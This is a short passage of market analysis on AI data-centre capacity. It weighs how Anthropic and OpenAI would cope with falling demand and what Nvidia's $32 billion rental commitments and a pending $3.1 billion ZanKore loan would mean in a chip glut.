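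Anthropic would still survive a moderate fall in demand more easily than OpenAI, because its losses are far smaller relative to its revenue. But that would not let it replace OpenAI as a customer, because even if its sales only stopped growing, it would have more capacity on order than it could use and would look for ways to take less.

Nvidia has promised to spend $32 billion renting capacity from smaller cloud companies, which would pay for about 2.4 gigawatts for one year at Oracle's price. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a $3.1 billion loan to a company called ZanKore is still waiting for an Nvidia contract of this kind, whose terms haven't been finalized. In a glut, Nvidia would have to pay for idle chips while selling fewer new ones.
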